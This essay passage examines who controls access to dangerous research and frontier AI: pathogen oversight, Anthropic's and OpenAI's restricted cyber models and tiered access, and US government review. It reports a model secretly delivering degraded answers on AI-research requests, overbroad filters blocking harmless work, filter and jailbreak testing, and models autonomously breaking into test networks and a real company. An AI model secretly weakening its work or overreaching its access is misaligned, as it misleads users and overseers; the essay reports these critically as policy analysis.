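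NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up a review body. These steps were due in October and November 2026, and it is unclear whether the agencies met the deadlines.

### Too lenient or too vague

The two sides' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby put the chance that one laboratory's work on virulent, transmissible flu would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Fouchier answered that, given the precautions in his laboratory, it would happen less than once in 33 billion years. No laboratory has a long enough record to show which estimate is right. Many scientists suspect that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial caused the 1977 flu pandemic, in which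 a strain that had disappeared for 20 years returned almost unchanged.

The evidence that the field judged itself too leniently is strongest on procedure. Funders used an undefined test to choose which proposals to refer, three proposals reached the panel in about five years, and both GAO and the field's own advisers found the rules inadequate. These failings do not show that the approved experiments were reckless, and the board found that both bird flu teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions. No one has produced memos showing that officials knowingly put grants ahead of safety, and a charge of self-serving capture would need such evidence. NIH's reliance on EcoHealth's assurances is consistent with capture, but it could also mean that the agency lacked the information to check them.

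Critics of the new rules can point to low-risk tuberculosis research that was paused for over a year. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so the pause has probably done the public some harm. The critics' broader warnings are still predictions. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, who thinks the government wants to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Lipsitch thinks the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Many ASM members depend on research grants, which is a reason to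 check its warning but not to dismiss it.

It is also uncertain how much the riskiest experiments have contributed to vaccines. In 2023 GAO wrote that this type of research had led to influenza vaccines. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. GAO based this finding on 11 publications, seven of them commentaries, and on several policy reports and interviews with eight experts, so it is more a summary of opinion than a measurement of the research's contribution.

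Even if the riskiest experiments have produced few vaccines, that does not justify stopping research on tuberculosis or antibodies. Both complaints could be right, because they are mostly about different experiments. The new body's random audits could test the first complaint by estimating how much risky work scientists fail to report, but the policy does not require the body to publish the results.

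## AI companies deciding who may use their strongest models

AI companies sell the models they restrict, much as NIH pays for the experiments it judges. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, now decide, largely by rules they wrote themselves, which security teams and scientists may use the full capabilities of their frontier models (those that are the most capable at the time, or close to it).

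### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It released only a small version at first, fearing that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published their own copy. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

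A staged release only delays access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall them. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let approved customers send text to the model over the internet. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, named this approach *structured access*, which means letting people use a model through a controlled service, with conditions and monitoring, without giving them the model. The developer can refuse some requests, record the rest and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Shevlane saw this as a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Structured access also makes the developer a gatekeeper that usually earns money from each user it admits.

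### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could also use the model to find flaws, so Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

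These trusted partners, organisations chosen to receive a restricted model before or instead of the public, could search for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days and suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

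On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access too, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

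The launch partners Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and the first three also resell its models. But an impartial committee would probably have picked them too, because so much of the world's computing depends on their products. Google also competes with Anthropic in frontier models. Their selection is therefore poor evidence of favouritism. A better test would be to compare less famous organisations that buy from Anthropic with equally important ones that don't, if outsiders could do so.

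### One model sold as two products

A week after the June expansion, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms with the same weights. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public with filters for dangerous subjects, and offered Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cyber filters. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, which was 40% of its rates for the Preview.

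According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, the cyber filter works in two stages. A detector screens the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. When Anthropic ran 410 attempts to build attacks on a browser engine, the filter flagged 407, after 27 steps on average.

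The filters also stopped harmless work. Anthropic estimated that the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but they interrupted about 21% of attempts at one benchmark of command-line tasks. They also covered most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad filters to release Fable 5 sooner.

Seven days earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in under three months the company had gone from treating such a model as too disruptive for the public to selling one. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week before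 the launch.

A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to release its best product. Still, the two statements can be reconciled. On 2 June Anthropic described the challenge as building safeguards that were both strong and precise, and a week later it released safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Participants in a bounty programme had tested them for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the filters on almost any request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

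A US export directive interrupted access to both models that month. In October Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements for security work with three levels of access, and said that Glasswing partners would move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Level | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
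| Defense | Investigating attacks, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The US government helps review every application for the highest level of access. A new applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and identify work that it can't do with Red Team access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Anthropic's original partners qualified because their software was important. They might all pass the new test, but if they don't have to take it, they keep their access because they were invited early.

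### OpenAI's verified defenders

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria, such as identity checks, and says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

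Verified users got fewer refusals when they asked existing models for help with security work. OpenAI first released a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted. It also gave that model to government testers in the United States and Britain. So OpenAI automated admission at the lower levels but still chose who got the most dangerous tool.

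OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, gives verified defenders access and tools for finding and repairing flaws. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company is offering $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The subsidy helps defenders who could not afford access, and it may also make them long-term customers.

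### How dangerous the models are

Whether these restrictions are reasonable depends first on what the models can do. In June the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside. No model had yet completed the institute's attack on a similar network with basic defences.

Six months later the institute published results for a much harder network. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had planted a way to break in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity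 agency responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The tests therefore do not show that a member of the public could do the same. The results still show how much depends on the safeguards, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly even though it was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the top cyber level in its own risk framework.

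Restricting a model gives defenders more time, though perhaps not much. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By then the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 about as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder. Models whose weights anyone can download are further behind. In 2025 they trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months on the institute's cyber tests. The gap had since narrowed, but the institute would not predict whether they would match the latest jump in frontier capability.

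### Limits on AI research

Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable 5 to build other frontier models. Both its safety argument and its commercial interest supported this decision.

In the first version of Fable 5's system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of its work without the user knowing, for example by altering the user's prompt or the model's internal activity. The company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted the day after the system card, reproduces it.

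Anthropic's launch announcement listed three kinds of filter: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). In it, the company promised to tell users whenever one of these applied. The announcement did not mention the fourth, hidden limit, which the company disclosed only in the 319-page system card.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the restriction strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card to say that Opus 4.8 would handle the affected requests and that users would see a notice. The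 restriction remained, and Anthropic warned that it might block more harmless requests while it refined the filters.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) offers a security argument for hiding the limit. People trying to get around a filter learn from each visible refusal but learn little from a slightly worse answer. The same argument applies to cyberattacks, yet Anthropic had made its refusals of those requests visible. Secrecy also prevented honest users from reporting mistakes. The essay describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether the limit covered their work. The complaint about disclosure was justified because a researcher who read only the announcement would have trusted answers that Anthropic might have deliberately weakened.

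The restriction itself is harder to judge. Anthropic said it feared speeding up developers whose models pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It also said that a model with hidden harmful aims could do the most damage by sabotaging research at another frontier developer, so discouraging those developers from using Fable 5 would reduce that danger. Both concerns are reasonable, although Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe the first risk was.

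Anthropic's restriction depended on the type of work, regardless of the developer's safeguards, whereas a rule aimed at poor safeguards would have admitted rivals with good ones. The restriction also reinforced existing terms of service that ban using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic's own staff still used Mythos 5 for AI research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that this would advance the frontier anyway while giving the leading company more power over everyone else.

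Anthropic could answer that it knows its own safeguards and can't inspect a rival's. That would be a good reason for Anthropic to demand evidence from rivals, as it does from security teams, but not to refuse them all. The system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading, which suggests that some staff thought of them partly in terms of competition. But the heading is weak evidence of motive, since it could refer to the ban on competing uses. The small share of traffic affected doesn't rule out a competitive motive either, because there are few frontier developers and a limit designed to hold them back would also affect very little traffic.

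### Customers, competitors and independent researchers

A company that sells access can err in both directions, as licensing boards do. If it gains by approving paying customers and refusing rivals, it will tend to be too lenient with customers and too strict with rivals.

This conflict may matter most in security software. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that scans companies' code for flaws, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that it now runs on the restricted Mythos 5.2. A competing security firm needs separate approval to build a product on the same model. It may apply to offer a defensive product if customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

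These conditions could be sensible, because a customer who can prompt the model directly might misuse it. But they would amount to selective access if Anthropic held its own product to looser conditions. North Carolina's dentists had a similar conflict of interest when they decided whether non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. An auditor could settle this by applying the same written conditions to Claude Security and its competitors.

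Independent security researchers can apply only for Defense access. They must show photo identification and may also have to take a live selfie. Defense access lets them check whether a flaw is real, but developing attack tools requires Red Team access. A small testing firm without the industry's usual accreditations can get Red Team access by providing proof that it registered at least a year ago, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

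These requirements are easier for established firms to meet, like the fixed compliance costs Peltzman described. They also have a plausible safety purpose, since an organisation can supervise its staff and a criminal can pose as a lone researcher. But some skilled people will lose access because they have no employer, however little risk they pose. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic's instructions list no way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

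Researchers who study AI face a different problem because the restricted model is also their subject. They cannot check a company's claims about a model without unfiltered access to it. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted the visible cyber and biology filters as frustrating but consistent, and thought the real harm came from the hidden research limit. Government institutes and invited evaluators can test the unfiltered models, which reduces the companies' monopoly on information about them, but these testers still depend on the developer for access.

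### Unfixed flaws and the charge of marketing

Glasswing was meant to make software safer, but finding flaws does that only if someone fixes them. Anthropic said in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. The announcement did not say how many had been fixed.

OpenAI reports that its ongoing review of 65 open-source projects through Daybreak has found 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which the projects' maintainers have accepted 458. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, even though OpenAI's project develops and tests the patches itself. The issue count includes findings that still need checking, so some may not be real flaws. A backlog of known, unrepaired flaws strengthens the case for keeping similar models from attackers. It also weakens the claim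 that giving defenders a model first makes everyone safer, at least until defenders have had time to repair what they find.

Critics have also said that warnings about dangerous models serve as advertising. The charge is plausible, because calling a product too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful, and scarcity attracts attention. The rapid move from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 made the earlier warnings look convenient. But the AI Security Institute, which sells no models, confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding it, and later kept Mythos 5 restricted even though that model fell in the lower of the two cyber-risk tiers in Anthropic's own framework. Proof that Anthropic benefited from the warnings would not show that they were dishonest.

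### Evidence that would separate caution from favouritism

The best evidence of whether Anthropic and OpenAI grant access according to risk would be their individual decisions. If they recorded each application, the evidence of risk, the answer, the reason and the time taken, an auditor could compare how they treated customers, rivals and unconnected applicants who presented the same risk. Similar treatment would support the companies' account, while a lasting difference that risk could not explain would be evidence of selective access. Both companies publish their main criteria and some totals, but neither appears to publish its refusals, and Anthropic has described most Glasswing partners only by industry.

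Internal papers on the AI research limit would also help. If the decision was honestly about safety, there should be an analysis, written before the launch, of which developers lacked safeguards and how much Fable 5 would speed them up. Messages about protecting market share would suggest a commercial motive instead. Anthropic has published general reasoning about the danger of accelerating AI, but not its deliberations about this limit.

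Outsiders can see when a company changes access to a model, but they can't tell why from the timing alone. After a rival releases an equally capable model, a company might loosen a restriction because it is losing customers or because the restriction no longer protects anyone. These reasons would be easier to tell apart if the company had stated in advance what result would lead it to open or close access. In April, Anthropic committed to waiting for better safeguards before a general release, but it set no measurable standard for them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Fable 5 met Anthropic's standard in June or Anthropic lowered it.

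## The US government deciding who may use frontier AI

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most dangerous models. That month the Trump administration issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to launch its next one only to approved customers. The administration has since finished a framework for reviewing new models, but has shown it only to companies it invited. The government lacks the developers' commercial conflict of interest because it does not sell AI, but the administration has political allies and opponents, and its military and intelligence agencies want to use the same models themselves.

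### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order requires officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers cannot look up the threshold, so they have to ask whether their models qualify.

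Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that took part could ask whether an unreleased model was covered, and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer would choose those partners together. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

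One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. The order also gives no one the right to enforce it in court, so a company that officials reject as a partner cannot sue under it.

### The June export directive

Ten days later, and three days after the launch of Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that Lutnick told the company to stop all foreigners, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. To avoid compliance problems, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, including Americans.

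The reason was a jailbreak whose seriousness was disputed. ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter, reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped prompt the letter. Amazon builds its own models, but it has also invested in Anthropic and resells Claude, so it had something to lose from the shutdown. The call is therefore weak evidence that a rival was using the government against Anthropic. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, makes a better criticism. It argues that even a sound technical case needed a trusted, standard process for checking it, and that officials had no such process and took one company's word over another's.

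The legal basis was also shaky. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But users of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its weights. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that future answers do not exist yet, and that the Commerce bureau in charge has said potential access is not a release of technology. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

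*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the American firms Dragos and Cisco among the organisations that kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Nationality is a poor measure of risk. As written, the directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring an agency that defends European networks. The government could answer that it cannot punish misuse abroad, which is true of a hostile spy service but is little reason to fear misuse by ENISA.

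In late June, officials let a small group of American security firms use Mythos 5, according to DW. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

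### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

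OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June. It objected to making such a process "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean officials saw a list and did not object. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that officials had to approve each partner.

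### Gold Eagle and the partner list

The June order also called for a clearinghouse to collect reports of software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had begun collecting and ranking flaws from several industries. Coordinating repairs would help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Glasswing and Daybreak have produced.

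According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC's sources were two people familiar with the matter. Quartz (2026) summarised the same report more cautiously, saying that Gold Eagle would create a central body whose approval developers would need before bringing partners into a launch. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

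That reply does not contradict CNBC's main claim, because a company could be free to stay out of the scheme and still have to accept the government's choice of partners once it joins. But CNBC's sources may have been wrong about Gold Eagle's role. The official announcement does not mention approving partners, and the June order covers the clearinghouse and the choice of partners in separate sections.

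Anthropic's rules of October 2026 are firmer evidence than either statement. Under them, the US government helps review every application for the highest level of cyber access, so officials have a continuing role in at least one company's decisions. The rules do not make clear whether officials can veto an applicant Anthropic wants to admit.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies three days later. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had no plans to publish the framework.

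Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but the framework defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review. During the review, developers and officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did.

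In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts that remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

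As of early December 2026, no US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Officials can still request a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, or try to impose one through export controls, as they did with Fable 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call this licensing in practice. The Foundation generally favours lighter rules for technology and the Center is close to the Democratic Party, so the two think tanks usually disagree about regulation.

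It is fair to say that the US government decided who could use frontier AI in the summer of 2026, when two leading developers waited for officials' approval before they sold a model widely. This is less certain for later models, because nobody outside the process knows what would happen to a developer that declined a review.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had good reasons to act quickly. Models that could find and exploit serious software flaws had arrived within a few months, and no American statute dealt with them. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents of its own. Congress can take years to pass a law, and Gao reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could change enormously in that time.

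Early access can also protect the public. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. If the people who maintain power grids and operating systems get a new model first, they can repair some flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Under the June order, officials should help organisations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. A developer might overlook these organisations because they spend little.

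Some secrecy is also easy to justify. Publishing a test of cyber capabilities would show foreign spies which attacks worry American officials most. Developers could also use the test to train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies will not hand over unreleased models unless officials protect their trade secrets.

These reasons justify hiding the test but not the whole framework. Trump's order requires officials to classify the benchmarking process but leaves them free to publish the rest. Without revealing any test questions, they could state who may apply to be a trusted partner, how long a review may last and how a company can object. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling". Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside criticism.

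Moving quickly also caused problems. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed. The result, in words quoted by PYMNTS, was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Gao reports that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work jointly, so no single official was in charge. The division of work between Japan's two nuclear regulators was similarly unclear before Fukushima.

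### Rewarding allies and punishing opponents

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when Lutnick wrote his letter. In February 2026 it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work within about a day of the government's move against Anthropic.

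The export directive against the same company four months later looked like retaliation to some people. The article in War on the Rocks accepts that an objective observer could see personal animosity as a factor, though its argument does not rely on that. The Center for American Progress cites the administration's record of using federal power against opponents, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly.

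The best evidence that officials were not retaliating against Anthropic is their treatment of OpenAI. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon, yet officials restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic. But they were gentler with OpenAI. It received a request before launch and kept some customers during the 13-day wait for a general release, whereas Anthropic received a binding order after launch and lost all its Fable 5 customers for almost three weeks.

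Timing may explain the difference in treatment, since OpenAI had been discussing its model with officials for weeks. The government's technical findings on the two models would be more informative. If Fable 5's safeguards were clearly weaker than GPT-5.6's, officials had a reason to treat Anthropic more severely. If the findings were similar, the February dispute would be a more plausible explanation. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic before the August meeting.

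After meeting AI executives at the G7 summit in June, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. But on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The US government had been one of the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview. Evidently, some agencies were treating Anthropic as a useful supplier while others were treating it as a danger.

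The Center for American Progress imagines worse abuses. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back a model that competes with one the president's family has invested in. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But without a published list of partners or recorded reasons for choosing them, outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

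Trump may also give the government a commercial interest that it now lacks. He said in June that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, R&D World reports. If the government owned shares in one developer, it could raise their value by delaying a rival's model.

### How companies shape the rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence through 17 interviews with experts two years before the framework existed. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems policymakers discuss, came up most often, in 15 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Officials' deference to high-status companies and influence over the media each came up in seven. These counts reflect what the experts chose to mention, so they do not measure how much influence companies had.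 The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules or rules that put some goals too far above others.

One case of advocacy since then is traceable. Trump had planned to sign a version of the order on 21 May. Hours before the ceremony, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned him to argue that its 90-day review would slow American developers in their race with China. Trump cancelled the ceremony and, 12 days later, signed a version that limited the review to 30 days. Lawfare reports that critics of the draft also feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, as it arguably did within a month.

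This sequence meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because business leaders set out to change the policy and it then moved the way they wanted. Whether the change harmed the public is much less clear. Only 63 days separated the announcement of Mythos Preview from the release of Fable 5, and 56 days separated GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer might have had a successor ready before officials finished a 90-day review. The executives may have had a good argument, but officials with little technical staff may need more than 30 days to understand a new model.

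Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among the largest developers, then had an early say in the framework by commenting on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Stan, citing a report by Semafor, writes that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. Some smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August, but companies without an invitation did not know the thresholds or who was on the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

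The secrecy probably does less direct harm to small companies than the coalition's letter suggests, because most of them make models too weak for the framework to cover. It would matter more to a company approaching the frontier, which could not tell investors whether its next model would face a delay. It also matters to companies that use AI. A security firm with a month's head start on a powerful model can offer customers something its competitors cannot. RUSI points out that being named a trusted partner may be very valuable commercially, and that developers hope for government contracts. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

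AI companies disagree about regulation, however. According to Gao, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI wants a single national standard, and Google proposes an independent body that the industry would support and the government would oversee. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

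The framework exempts open models, as those three companies wanted. One respectable reason for the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme cannot bind the Chinese companies that release many of the best open models. Open models also usually trail the frontier, so few of them would count as state of the art. But "state of the art" is a relative standard, and the danger depends on what a model can do. Once an open model matches Mythos Preview, it can attack the same software, even if better closed models exist by then. The exemption would be better evidence of capture if internal papers showed that officials had considered this risk and given way to the companies, but no such papers are public.

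### Security agencies with their own uses for AI

The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough for the framework to cover. Before the order, a civilian standards office ran most of the government's tests of frontier models. The NSA has far more expertise in cyberattacks, which is a strong argument for involving it. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable for that work.

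Early access revives the conflict of interest from the disputes over cryptography. If the NSA used its 30 days to find a flaw in a common operating system, it could tell the manufacturer, which would protect the public, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The published order does not require agencies to report the flaws they find during early access. The unpublished framework may, since the order calls for rules on how the government uses the models. Gold Eagle could also help if agencies submit the flaws they find. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used early access to stockpile flaws, but outsiders would be unlikely to see any.

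Military and intelligence agencies are also becoming large customers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes a second presidential directive that requires them to adopt frontier models "without delay" and bars suppliers from disabling systems that soldiers depend on. Officials under this pressure have a reason to want a model for their agency quickly, even if they worry about its release to everyone else. Suppliers that resist can be punished, as Anthropic was in its dispute with the Pentagon for restricting how the government used its model. If the same officials influence when a developer may release its products, refusing their terms becomes riskier for the developer.

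These agencies would probably err on the strict side when deciding whether others get access, as officials who classify documents do, and for the same reason. Unlike those officials, the agencies can exempt themselves from the restriction.

### What the European Union has published

The EU also claims a right to examine frontier models, but sets it out in a public law. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. RUSI considers this contrast the central issue, since government access to models is not illegitimate in itself.

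| | US order and framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above a classified cyber threshold | General-purpose models, with extra duties above a published level of training compute |
| Official access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | On a request that gives its legal basis and reasons |
| Refusal by the developer | Allowed in law | Punishable by a fine |
| Challenge in court | No rights under the order | Review by the EU's courts |

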